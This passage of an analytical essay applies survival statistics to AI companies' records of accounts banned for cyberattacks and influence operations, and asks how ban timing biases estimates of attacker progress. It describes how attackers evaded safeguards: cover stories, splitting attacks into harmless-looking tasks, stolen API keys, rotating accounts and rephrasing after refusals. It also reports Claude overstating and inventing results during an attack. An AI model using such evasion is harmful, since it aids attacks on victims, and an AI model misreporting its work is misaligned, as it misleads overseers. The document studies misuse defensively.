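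The drawback is that the answer depends on those forms. Czado and Van Keilegom applied the method to 1,549 Black patients with localized pancreatic cancer, of whom 777 had died of it. They treated the other 772, who were alive or had died of something else, as censored. With log-normal curves, the estimated τ was 0.12 for a Clayton copula, 0.80 for a Frank copula and 0.97 for a Gumbel copula. Switching to Weibull curves lowered the Frank estimate to 0.30. The choice of model also changes the estimated median time to death from the cancer, which is about 26 months under the log-normal model with independent censoring and about 11 months under the model with a Gumbel copula.

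The Gumbel model with log-normal curves fitted much better than the other models tried, which is a reason to prefer it to them. But by Tsiatis's result, a model that assumes independence and uses less conventional curves would fit the same records at least as well. So a good fit supports the combination of curve and copula only if there is some other reason to believe in the curve. No such reason is obvious for attackers' time to lateral movement, particularly if the records mix novices and professionals.

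Recorded traits can also help overturn the result. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which they do so in two common kinds of regression model. The conditions are demanding. The traits' effects on both hazards must vary over an unlimited range, so a skill grade with a few levels would not be enough.

### How bounds changed the verdict on cancer

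In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (2006), Honoré and Lleras-Muney used weaker assumptions and still reached a clear conclusion. President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, and thirty years later many people considered it a failure. The age-adjusted cancer death rate was about 199 per 100,000 in both 1973 and 2000, while deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen sharply.

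The two trends may be connected, because people saved from a heart attack can later die of cancer. Their risk of cancer may be higher than average, since smoking, obesity and heavy drinking contribute to both diseases. An analyst who treats deaths from heart disease as independent censoring finds little or no progress against cancer. Among children and adolescents, who rarely die of heart disease, cancer mortality had fallen by more than half.

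In an earlier version of the paper, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004) explain Peterson's bounds with an example. If 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease by age 60 and 10% of cancer, the survival rate from cancer at that age is between 75% and 90%. When they calculated such ranges for 1970 and 2000, they could not tell whether survival had improved or got worse.

Honoré and Lleras-Muney therefore added an assumption about change over time. In one model, everyone's potential time to death from cancer is multiplied by the same factor between the two dates, and everyone's potential time to death from cardiovascular disease by another. They assumed nothing about how the two times are related within a person. The resulting bounds on the factors were fairly tight and showed much larger improvements in cancer than earlier estimates had. Their working paper puts the increase in time until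 death from cancer at about 10% for white men and 20% for white women.

An analyst comparing attackers before and after the release of a new AI model could do something similar. The analyst would assume that the new model shortens every attacker's time to lateral movement by the same factor, and that a change in enforcement multiplies every attacker's time to a ban by another factor. Bans could then depend on progress in any way. But the first assumption would be wrong if the new model helped novices much more than professionals, which is quite plausible.

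Willems and colleagues use recorded traits to narrow the range. They choose a formula that links the traits to the chance of an event by a given date, and keep only the coefficients that satisfy Peterson's bounds for every kind of person. Among 476 Black men with localized pancreatic cancer, they concluded that greater age and a larger tumour raised the chance of dying of the disease within six months, whatever the reasons for censoring. For death within 12 months, the effect of tumour size was no longer clear.

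Heavy censoring weakens this method too. In simulations with 2,000 records, independent censoring and a true effect of 1, the average interval was 0.51 to 1.29 when about 30% of the records were censored. When about 65% were censored, the average interval was −0.05 to 2.14, so the analyst usually could not tell that the effect was positive. Bans censor 74% of the accounts in the 1,000-account table.

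### Bounds on the published count

Anthropic recorded AI use for lateral movement on 54 of the 832 banned accounts. Without bans, those 54 would still have used AI this way, and any of the other 778 might have done so later. The share without bans is therefore between 6.5% and 100%.

The upper bound is 100% because the published data do not show which attackers had already given up. If, for example, 300 of the 778 had clearly abandoned their attacks before the ban, the upper bound would fall to 532 of 832, or 64%. A sensitivity analysis with k is not possible either, because it would need the rate at which comparable attackers progressed while their accounts stayed open, and the study includes neither unbanned accounts nor dates.

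The lower bound includes requests for tools as well as actual movement, and it covers only the 832 accounts, so the share among all malicious accounts on the platform could be much lower than 6.5%.

The bounds cannot confirm a trend. If the observed share rose from 5% in one half-year to 8% in the next, the two ranges would be 5% to 100% and 8% to 100%. The share without bans could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The same uncertainty applies to the shift towards later stages that Guru and colleagues report.

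### Whether such ranges are too wide to use

A range of 6.5% to 100% is almost no answer. Willems and colleagues, who work with Peterson's bounds, also call them wide and uninformative on their own. A security team that has to set priorities might reasonably prefer a single figure, even if it rests on a doubtful assumption.

The records cannot justify a narrower range, so it would have to rest on something else. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) shows that single figures can suggest a conclusion the data alone don't support. It compares models that predict when an event will happen, first with the usual weighting for independent censoring and then with bounds that allow any relation between censoring and the event. The weighted analysis ranked the models in all three applications, but the bounds supported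 its ranking in only one, a set of mortgage data with little censoring.

Their work also shows that the range for the difference between two models can be narrower than the models' separate ranges would suggest. When both models predict the same person's event, they are judged against the same unknown event time, so that time cannot be early for one model and late for the other.

The complaint is a better objection to treating every value in the range as equally plausible. In the 1,000-account table, 86% is correct only if every banned attacker would have succeeded, yet a fifth of the unbanned attackers in stage 1 gave up. An analyst with evidence against such an extreme should use that evidence to limit k and publish the narrower range along with the reason. Nothing in the records makes the midpoint, 49%, more likely than 30% or 70%.

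How precise the estimate must be depends on the decision. Suppose a company would add a costly safeguard if more than 10% of attackers would reach lateral movement if none were banned. In the 1,000-account example, the lower bound is 12%, so the company can decide without assuming anything about the banned attackers. If the threshold is 50%, the bounds do not settle the decision, which depends on whether k is above or below about 0.79. The company then needs to find out whether the attackers it bans are much less likely to progress than those it has not yet caught.

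## Does the timing of a ban depend on the attacker's progress?

Of the four ways to treat a ban, only independent censoring assumes that the ban's timing is unrelated to how close the attacker is to the next stage. AI companies' published accounts of their methods suggest that the two are often connected, and that assuming otherwise can make estimates of attackers' progress too high or too low.

### How companies find the accounts they ban

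According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team that investigates misuse finds suspicious activity through detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Broadly, a company can find an attacker through automated detection, human investigation or an outside tip, though these overlap because an alarm or a tip often starts an investigation.

Automated detection can be very fast. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude set up to spot particular violations during a conversation. Some bans come even sooner. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that created four accounts on 22 October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's systems banned two of the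 accounts before the group sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two.

An account like this adds nothing to a survival curve, because the analyst never observes the attacker at work. It also has no activity to match against ATT&CK, so Guru and colleagues could not have included it among their 832 accounts. If attackers who hide carelessly are also worse at breaking into networks, fast bans make the Kaplan-Meier estimate too high. But the North Korean campaign shows that careless attackers can still succeed. Outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims.

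Twitter's suspensions show how early a platform can act. In *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) studied accounts that posted about the invasion of Ukraine or the French presidential election. Among accounts created during the study and later suspended, the median lifespan was one day. The study covered only a few weeks of posts for each event, which biases the result towards short lifespans. More active users generally lasted longer, perhaps because Twitter was slower to act against them, though accounts that last longer also have more time to post. Twitter did not disclose when or why it suspended accounts, so the study used each account's last appearance in the data as its suspension date.

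Other alarms respond to what attackers do late in an attack. Guru and colleagues found that dumping credentials and planting web shells (scripts that let an attacker control a server remotely) were three to five times as common among the highest-risk attackers as among attackers overall. Anthropic's expanded classifiers look for such techniques. An alarm for credential dumping may trigger a ban just as the attacker obtains the passwords needed to reach a second machine, and bans like that make the estimate of how far attackers get too low.

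Serious misuse can also last longer. Anthropic describes a Chinese group that used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months, across 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics. The group appears to have compromised major telecoms providers and government databases. Anthropic found it through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts look for misuse without waiting for an alarm.

A company may also keep watching an operation after detecting it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes an operation by the Chinese company MiniMax to train its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic detected the operation, which was not a cyberattack, while it was still active and could follow it from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model. When Anthropic released a new model during the operation, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

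Observing serious cases for longer can distort a survival curve considerably. Suppose half of all attackers are serious and have a 5% chance of moving laterally each day, while the other half are minor and have a 1% chance. Without bans, 41% would move laterally within 20 days. Now suppose the company closes all the minor accounts after day 5 but keeps the serious ones open for investigation until day 20. From day 6, the risk set contains only serious attackers, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate applies their 5% daily chance to everyone and gives 60% by day 20.

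Outside tips can come at any stage of an attack. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Neither case was a network intrusion, but victims and security firms can report intrusions in the same way. How closely a ban's timing is tied to the attacker's progress then depends on what the outsider noticed. A hospital that finds its files encrypted can report the attack only after it has succeeded, while a researcher who traces a group's servers may report the group before it has attacked anyone.

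### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The best-documented case combines several of these mechanisms. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by GTG-1002, a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, and the investigation confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

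Without bans, the group's success rate may have been higher than a handful out of 30. Some of the other targets may have withstood the attack, but the group may still have been working on others when it lost its accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how many targets were in each category.

The group had told Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms and was testing their clients' defences. It also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation. In Anthropic's account, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection" eventually. This trigger is probably related to progress, although it is not tied to any one stage. An attacker who gets into a network has more to do there, such as mapping internal systems and testing stolen passwords on them, and so sends Claude more requests, which would bring the ban forward. But an attacker with a convincing cover story both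 lasts longer before being banned and gets further. One case cannot show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

The attack was also fast compared with the investigation. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find and exploit a vulnerability, and start exploring the internal network. Extracting data from a database took another two to six hours. Human operators spent only minutes approving each step. An intrusion under way when the ten-day investigation began could therefore have finished before the ban, leaving a complete record of its lateral movement. The ban was more likely to cut short attempts that needed several days, so records of this campaign may over-represent quick successes.

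The ban may have made little difference for some victims. Evidence suggests that the group passed its access on to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted, and Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude.

Anthropic gives no dates for the individual bans, so it is unclear whether their order depended on the group's progress. If investigators found the busiest accounts first, the group's most advanced work probably stopped first. If they followed technical traces the accounts shared, the order may have had little to do with progress.

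The logs can also be wrong. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen credentials that didn't work. An analyst who didn't check the logs might record lateral movement that never happened. This would affect the count of events more than the weights, because the company's alarms respond to the same logs, whether or not they are accurate.

### Are the causes of bans on record?

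Weighting can correct for bans that depend on progress by counting each remaining account more heavily to stand in for similar banned ones. It requires a record of everything that affects both the ban and the attacker's later progress. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that the record is complete, but suggest adding the recorded causes one at a time to see how much the estimate moves. This shows how much each recorded cause matters, but an important one could still be missing from the record even if the estimate is stable.

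An AI company is in some ways better placed than a hospital, because many of its reasons for bans are already in its own systems. If a classifier's score led to a ban, for example, the company can store it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists reasons for bans, including repeated violations of the usage policy, account creation from an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service. Bans for repeated violations depend on what the attacker does, but a ban for location may be closer to independent censoring, at least among attackers from the same country, because it can happen at any stage of an attack.

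Bans prompted by tips are the hardest to handle. When a victim's complaint leads to a ban, the account's log may not show the intrusion behind the complaint. Two accounts can then look identical up to the day of the ban, even though one attacker had already used other tools to reach a second machine. To account for this, the company would have to record when the tip arrived and what it contained.

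Medical researchers have checked how well such corrections work. Latimer, Dewdney and Campioni (2024), in *A cautionary tale*, reanalysed a trial of the cancer drug panitumumab in which 176 of the 232 patients (76%) in the comparison group later switched to the drug. The uncorrected hazard ratio for death was 1.00, so patients assigned to the drug died at the same rate as the others. Related trials that did not allow switching, together with genetic evidence about which patients could benefit, pointed to a true ratio of about 0.76.

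Latimer and colleagues tried several versions of weighting, using either 33 or 15 recorded traits, and several versions of other methods. Some versions of weighting and two-stage estimation came close to the expected answer. Others gave results near the edge of the plausible range, and a few of the two-stage estimates fell outside it. The researchers had little data from after the patients' cancer had progressed, when most of the switching took place. Without the outside evidence, they could not have known which versions to trust. Nobody has published comparable evidence of what happens when attackers are not banned.

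### When a request always leads to a ban

Weighting also requires that every kind of attacker have some chance of keeping the account. A company can easily break this condition, for example by immediately banning anyone who asks Claude to map a victim's internal network, which would be a sensible security policy.

In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, 40 ask for such a map. Without bans, 30 of those 40 would move laterally, as would 3 of the other 60, who already know the network, for a progression rate of 33%. Under the company's rule, all 40 are banned when they ask for the map, and the analyst sees 3 of the remaining 60 move laterally, or 5%.

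Recording the reason for the ban does not help here. Software may still produce a weighted estimate from the 60 remaining accounts, but none of them is comparable to the 40 that were banned. The records show only that progression without bans lies between 3% and 43%. If the rule had missed one in ten of these attackers at random, 4 would have kept their accounts and 3 of those would have moved laterally. Counting each of those 3 as ten gives 30, and adding the 3 from the other 60 accounts gives the correct estimate of 33%.

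Xuan and colleagues call this a structural violation. A larger sample cannot fix it, because with 100,000 attackers the rule would ban 40,000 and leave the same range. They distinguish it from a practical violation, where some attackers of a given kind could have kept their accounts but by chance none did. More data can help with that. The earlier example of serious and minor attackers also has a structural violation. The company closed every minor account after day 5, so even an analyst who knew which attackers were minor would have none left to follow.

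Rules based on totals can have the same effect. Anthropic warns API customers based on ongoing thresholds of violations across the whole account, though it describes these thresholds only for warnings. If it also banned every account that passed a certain number of violations, attackers whose methods take many requests could never appear in the later part of the curve, while those who needed only a few would remain.

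A rule that bans an account when it makes a certain request does not distort estimates of how long attackers take to reach that request, but the records contain nothing about later stages such as data theft.

### Blocked requests

A company can also refuse a single request and leave the account open, as Anthropic sometimes does on its most capable models. The analyst can still see what the attacker does next on the platform, so a refusal does not censor the record. It can change the attack, however, because the attacker may rephrase the request, switch to another tool or give up.

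One of Anthropic's influence cases shows this kind of adjustment. Claude refused to help the operators in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. According to Anthropic, the operators then attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. Their recorded activity after the refusal was therefore partly a response to it.

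In clinical trials, intercurrent events are events that happen after a trial begins and, in a definition Xuan and colleagues quote, affect "either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements". A ban affects whether later measurements exist, and a block affects how to interpret them. Suppose 20 of 100 attackers ask for help with lateral movement, the model blocks every request, and 12 of the 20 then manage it with other software. An analyst would observe a share of 20% by counting requests, or 0% by counting only help the model gave. The true share of attackers who moved laterally is 12%, but the log doesn't show it.

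Blocking requests can also lengthen the records. If a company starts refusing requests that it used to ban people for, attackers stay on the platform longer and have more time to show what they want to do next.

### The rise in risk scores

The timing of bans also affects comparisons over time, such as the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

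A simple model shows how much a change in timing alone can do. Let λ be the daily hazard of reaching some stage and μ the daily hazard of a ban, both constant and independent of each other. If nobody gives up, the company eventually bans every account, and the observed share that reached the stage first is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> λe<sup>−(λ + μ)t</sup> dt = λ/(λ + μ).

The exponential is the chance that neither event has happened by time t, and λ is the rate at which attackers who are still waiting reach the stage. The mean time to a ban is 1/μ. In each column of this table, the attackers behave the same way and only the speed of enforcement changes.

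| Mean time to a ban | Observed share if λ = 0.01 a day | Observed share if λ = 0.05 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9.1% | 33% |
| 15 days | 13.0% | 43% |
| 25 days | 20.0% | 56% |

With λ at 0.01, increasing the mean time to a ban from 10 to 15 days raises the observed share from 9.1% to 13.0%. The second column matches the published figures only if the mean time to a ban grows two and a half times. An increase from 10 to 15 days would account for less than half of the rise. The risk score also isn't an attack stage. The table therefore shows that slower bans could produce a rise of this size, but not that they did.

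Better detection would normally mean faster bans, which in this model lower the observed share of higher-risk accounts. But it could also raise that share by finding attackers the company used to miss. Suppose there are 400 lower-risk and 400 higher-risk attackers in each half-year. In the first half, the company catches 200 of the lower-risk attackers and 100 of the higher-risk ones, so 33% of its banned accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 200 lower-risk attackers but catches 255 higher-risk ones, so the share rises to 56% even though the attackers have not changed.

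Anthropic improved its detection of serious attacks around September 2025, when the first half of the study ended and the second began. In August, it said that it was developing a classifier for intrusions carried out with coding agents, and that new systems to detect activity like the Vietnamese campaign were already running. In November, it reported improvements to its cyber classifiers after the GTG-1002 case. These changes are a reason to take Anthropic's concession about detection seriously, although nobody has published how many of the 832 accounts the new systems caught.

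The total number of bans also rose sharply. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals are evidence that enforcement as a whole changed, but they cover violations of every kind, so they don't show whether Anthropic was banning cyberattackers sooner or later than before.

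Guru and colleagues also point to what the attackers asked for. In the second half of the year, more attackers with low or medium skill used Claude in live operations, which had been rare outside a small high-risk group. One would expect this if AI was helping weaker attackers get further. But slower bans would also give those attackers more time to reach live operations, and detectors aimed at live operations would find more of the attackers who were already running them.

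The best evidence that Anthropic did not watch attackers for much longer is that the median stayed at 16 techniques per account. If it had watched them for two and a half times as long, one might expect it to have seen more techniques, though how many more depends on how soon attackers run out of new ones. Suppose a typical attacker shows 16 techniques in the first 10 days, and new ones appear at a rate proportional to the number not yet seen. After 25 days, an attacker with 40 techniques would show about 29, a rise that would be hard to miss, but an attacker with only 18 would show just under 18.

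The steady median is even weaker evidence against the other explanation, that Anthropic got better at finding dangerous attackers. The number of techniques correlates only weakly with the risk score (0.27), so Anthropic could catch many more high-risk attackers without changing the median much.

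## Does one banned account represent one attack?

The calculations so far have treated each account as one attacker carrying out one attack. Real attackers may use several accounts, somebody else's account, another company's model or no AI at all, so an attack can continue after a ban. This matters a great deal for estimates of progression without bans, which are about attackers. It matters less for progression with bans, which concerns only what happens through the account, though the account may have played only a small part in the attack. It hardly matters for descriptions of what people asked for on the banned accounts.

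Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. They describe 832 accounts, then report that 54 of 832 actors used AI for lateral movement, without saying whether anyone held more than one account. They may have merged some accounts, since the group behind the November 2025 espionage campaign has a single profile in the study even though Anthropic banned several of its accounts.

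### Attacks that outlast an account

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks that spring. This one person worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of them.

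The success rate depends on whether the analyst counts attackers, targets or keys. It is 1 of 1 by attacker and 33% by target, which is a minimum because some of the other 28 attacks may still have been under way when Anthropic intervened. The rate by key is unknown because Anthropic does not publish the number of keys or what the hacktivist did with each.

A study of banned accounts could miss this campaign. The attacker used keys stolen from legitimate customers, whom a company has little reason to ban. Any record under a stolen key also mixes the attacker's requests with the owner's.

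The same report covers extortionists whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took AI keys from several victims and used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed another company and continued an attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. The first malicious request under that key might be about the right start date for the attack on the retail chain, but it is too late for the nonprofit, so an analyst can need a separate start date for each victim even when the attackers used a single key.

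Other attackers open their own accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake political news. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that some state-linked groups pool accounts from several AI companies, so that losing one account does little to disrupt them.

Some attackers come back after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The operators now made far fewer images and more video scripts, and used other companies' tools for the videos. An analyst who expected the same mix of requests as before would have been wrong.

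The same report links an operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published the details. Similarly, Anthropic found an account producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform.

An operation can also continue without a replacement account. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Chinese influence operation it calls "Nine—emdash Line", journalists found part of the network still posting on X.

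These cases show that attacks can continue after a ban, but not how often they do. A company can report an attacker's return if it recognises them, but an attacker who quits after a ban leaves no second record.

### What happens to the estimates

Suppose every attacker needs 20 days of work to reach lateral movement. The company bans each account at the end of its sixth day, and the attacker opens another the next morning. Each attack then leaves four records. The first three each cover six days and show no lateral movement, while the fourth shows it on the account's second day.

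| | Counting accounts | Counting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share with lateral movement | 25% | 100% |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate of progression by day 2 | 25% | 0% |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate by day 6 | 25% | 0% |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate by day 20 | None, because no account lasts that long | 100% |

Every attacker takes 20 days to move laterally, and all of them succeed, but an analyst who counts accounts would conclude that a quarter of attackers do so within two days and that the rest make no progress before their bans.

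The average daily hazard is 5% whether or not the attack is split across accounts, because there is one lateral movement in 20 days of activity. If the hazard were constant, splitting the attack would not bias the Kaplan-Meier curve, because an attacker would be as likely to move laterally on the first day as on the nineteenth. The bias arises when the hazard changes during the attack, because the analysis treats the age of the account as the age of the attack.

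If the company can link the four accounts, the analyst can correct this with late entry. The second account joins the risk set on day 7 of the attack, the third on day 13 and the fourth on day 19.

Linking accounts takes judgement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account that posted a cartoon from one operation and had also posted images that "Nine—emdash Line" accounts had shared. OpenAI decided that this was not enough to establish a connection. In such cases, an analyst could calculate the results twice, once with only the firm links and once with the doubtful ones included.

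Even the records of correctly linked accounts may not go back to the start of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on covert campaigns. One prompt described an effort to spread false news of a dissident's death. Outside evidence dates that effort to August 2023, more than two years before the report. The account's record therefore included operations that had begun, and perhaps ended, without the account being used.

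Attackers who return also change progression with bans. In the invented table of 1,000 accounts, 12% of attackers reached stage 3, the company banned 74%, and 14% gave up. Now suppose that every banned attacker opens a new account and starts again from preparation with the same odds. The share of attackers who eventually reach stage 3 is

12% × (1 + 0.74 + 0.74² + ...) = 12%/(1 − 0.74) ≈ 46%.

The share of accounts that reach stage 3 is still 12%, because the 1,000 attackers now open about 3,850 accounts between them. If the attackers instead resume at the stage where the ban interrupted them, 60% of them reach stage 3. This matches the earlier estimate without bans, because a ban only delays them. In practice, some attackers would probably quit after a ban, and those who returned would keep some of their malware and stolen passwords.

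Several accounts from one attacker also contain less information than the same number from different attackers. If each attacker has m accounts, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two accounts with the same owner, then n accounts are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 832 accounts belonged to 208 attackers with four each, and ρ were 0.5. They would be worth about 333 independent accounts, and the margin of error on the 6.5% who used AI for lateral movement would grow from about 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Both m and ρ are illustrations, as nobody has published the real values.

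Bans on linked accounts are also not independent, which is a more serious problem. When investigators uncover a group, they usually close all the accounts they can tie to it. They may close an account used only for phishing because another account in the group had reached a second machine. Weighting based on the phishing account's own log cannot correct for this, just as it cannot correct for a ban prompted by a tip.

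One group may also divide an attack among its accounts. In a cluster of Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned, each account seemed to have its own job, such as configuring a server or adapting a browser extension. Together the accounts covered phishing, stealing passwords and controlling malware. An analyst who treated each account as a separate attacker would see several specialists, none of whom got far, and would underestimate how many techniques the operation used.

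One account can also cover several campaigns. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one account belonging to a French advertising agency, which changed its political line depending on who was paying. The analyst would have to divide that account's record among the campaigns rather than merge it with others.

### Asking for help and reaching a stage

Even if every account is linked correctly, the logs may not show whether an attacker reached a stage. In October 2025, the Chinese user with the status reports asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who later became prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found posts online that matched the description.

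Another case in that report has the opposite gap. People using accounts probably based in China drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, in what looked like an attempt to recruit them for intelligence work. OpenAI could not determine whether anyone sent the emails, so an analyst could count the case as a request for help with making first contact, but not as actual contact.

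An analyst should therefore decide which of three events to count, since each needs different evidence.

| Event | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The attacker asks for help with a stage | The account's log |
| The attacker reaches the stage with the model's help | The log, if the model carries out the work itself; otherwise partly outside it |
| The attacker reaches the stage by any means | Victims, investigators and other companies |

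In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, 20 ask a model for help with lateral movement. Eight of them succeed with its help, four succeed with other tools, and eight never succeed. Another ten move laterally without asking the model. So 20% of the attackers ask for help, 8% succeed with the model's help, and 22% succeed by any means. The 20% and 22% figures are close only by chance, because just 12 attackers both asked for help and succeeded.

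An attacker can also use AI without leaving a trace in a given company's records. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals planning a mass attack had a program to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The group is highly confident that they used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But it does not believe the model was Google's own, Gemini. Google identified the case by examining the program, and a count based on Gemini accounts would have missed it.

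The gap between requests and results is probably narrower for AI agents. The Russian-speaking malware developers in OpenAI's 2025 report used ChatGPT to write and debug code but not to run it, and OpenAI could not verify what they did elsewhere. But in most operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the AI carried out or coordinated the work, so the logs can include the commands and the responses from the victim's network. If attackers move from chatbots to agents, companies will record more lateral movement even if attackers are no more successful.

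### Reach when the company stops watching

The limits of a company's records are especially clear in influence operations. Anthropic can watch operators plan a campaign and write its material, but it says its visibility into the campaign "ends once it's live". It relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies to find out what happened next.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate the reach of these operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform. Category Two covers activity that appeared on several platforms but didn't spread significantly to real communities, and Category Four includes material that mainstream media picked up.

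A rating made when a company bans the accounts covers only the audience reached by then. Posts may stay online, and the operators may keep publishing by other means, so the eventual audience is right-censored, just as time to lateral movement is. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic rated it Category Two. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build a real audience, but the rating doesn't show whether the operation would have built one if it had continued.

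Anthropic rates eight of its nine influence cases. Only one, a Russian operation that broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic, is above Category Three. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to find a real audience, but early bans must explain some of these failures, as Anthropic acknowledges for several cases.

"Stop News" is better evidence of real failure because it continued for about a year after OpenAI first exposed it. In August 2025, its main X account for Africa had 172 followers. A YouTube channel linked to the operation had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that the videos had spread further.

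The ratings can also be too high. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnered with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Two. A published category is therefore a reliable minimum only if the evidence behind it is correct.

Other companies' bans also reduce a campaign's reach. The most viewed post that OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi, a meme on the art site Pixiv, had only 108 recorded views. But the ChatGPT user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI concluded that the evidence it could find was probably incomplete.

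A large audience does not show that AI was responsible for it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports on a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI rated Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

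Even when AI writes the material, its reach may depend on who posts it. In another Russian operation, a single prompt produced seven posts, and OpenAI later found six of them on X. One from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers had 57.

### Which accounts enter the data

As with the 832 accounts, attackers appear in such data only if the company detects them, bans them and has enough detail to classify their activity. This last condition can make late stages look more common than they are.

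Suppose a company bans 100 accounts, 60 of them so early that nobody can classify what the attacker was doing. Four of the other 40 show late-stage activity. If a study excludes the 60 unclassified accounts, those four make up 10% of its sample, though they are only 4% of all the banned accounts.

Early bans therefore bias the published share in two directions. They make it too low as an estimate of how many attackers would reach a late stage without bans, but they also make it too high by removing accounts with little activity from the denominator. In this example, the 10% would be correct if exactly six of the other 96 attackers would have reached a late stage without a ban. If none would have, the true figure is 4%, and if 30 would have, it is 34%. Nobody knows how many of the 96 would have reached a late stage, so the net direction of the bias is unknown.

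The published share of late-stage cases can rise when the company gets better at stopping attackers, even if the attackers have not changed. If the company bans minor attackers sooner, so that another 20 accounts close before anyone can classify them, the four late-stage cases become 4 of 20, or 20%.

Guru and colleagues do not say how many accounts they left out. If, for illustration, the 832 were 40% of the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, and none of the others had used AI for lateral movement, the share that had would fall from 6.5% to 2.6%. But some of the others might have, because an attacker who did most of the work elsewhere and asked Claude only one question about moving to a second machine might not have left enough detail for the study.

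*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) analysed 629 reports by commercial security firms and 71 by independent research centres, published between 2009 and 2018. It argues that the commercial reports are a truncated sample of cyber conflict, because firms investigate only some threats and publish only some of what they find. The reports help to sell security services, so firms favour attacks with unusual methods, prominent victims or well-known attackers. Attacks on charities, activists and journalists are less likely to appear, because these groups can rarely afford such services and attackers can often reach them with simple methods.

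Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. To check whether attackers seldom target such groups, Maschmeyer and colleagues also looked at individual attackers. One was APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Of 57 commercial reports on it, 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Yet in two investigations that published a breakdown of the group's phishing targets, civil society made up 21% and 36%, the second-largest category in both. Someone relying on the commercial reports would have underestimated how much APT28 targeted civil society.

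Anthropic chooses notable and novel cases for its reports, much as the security firms prefer unusual methods and prominent attackers. An AI company sells different products, so it may not favour the same victims. But a rising number of sophisticated attacks in such reports could still reflect what the company found worth publishing.

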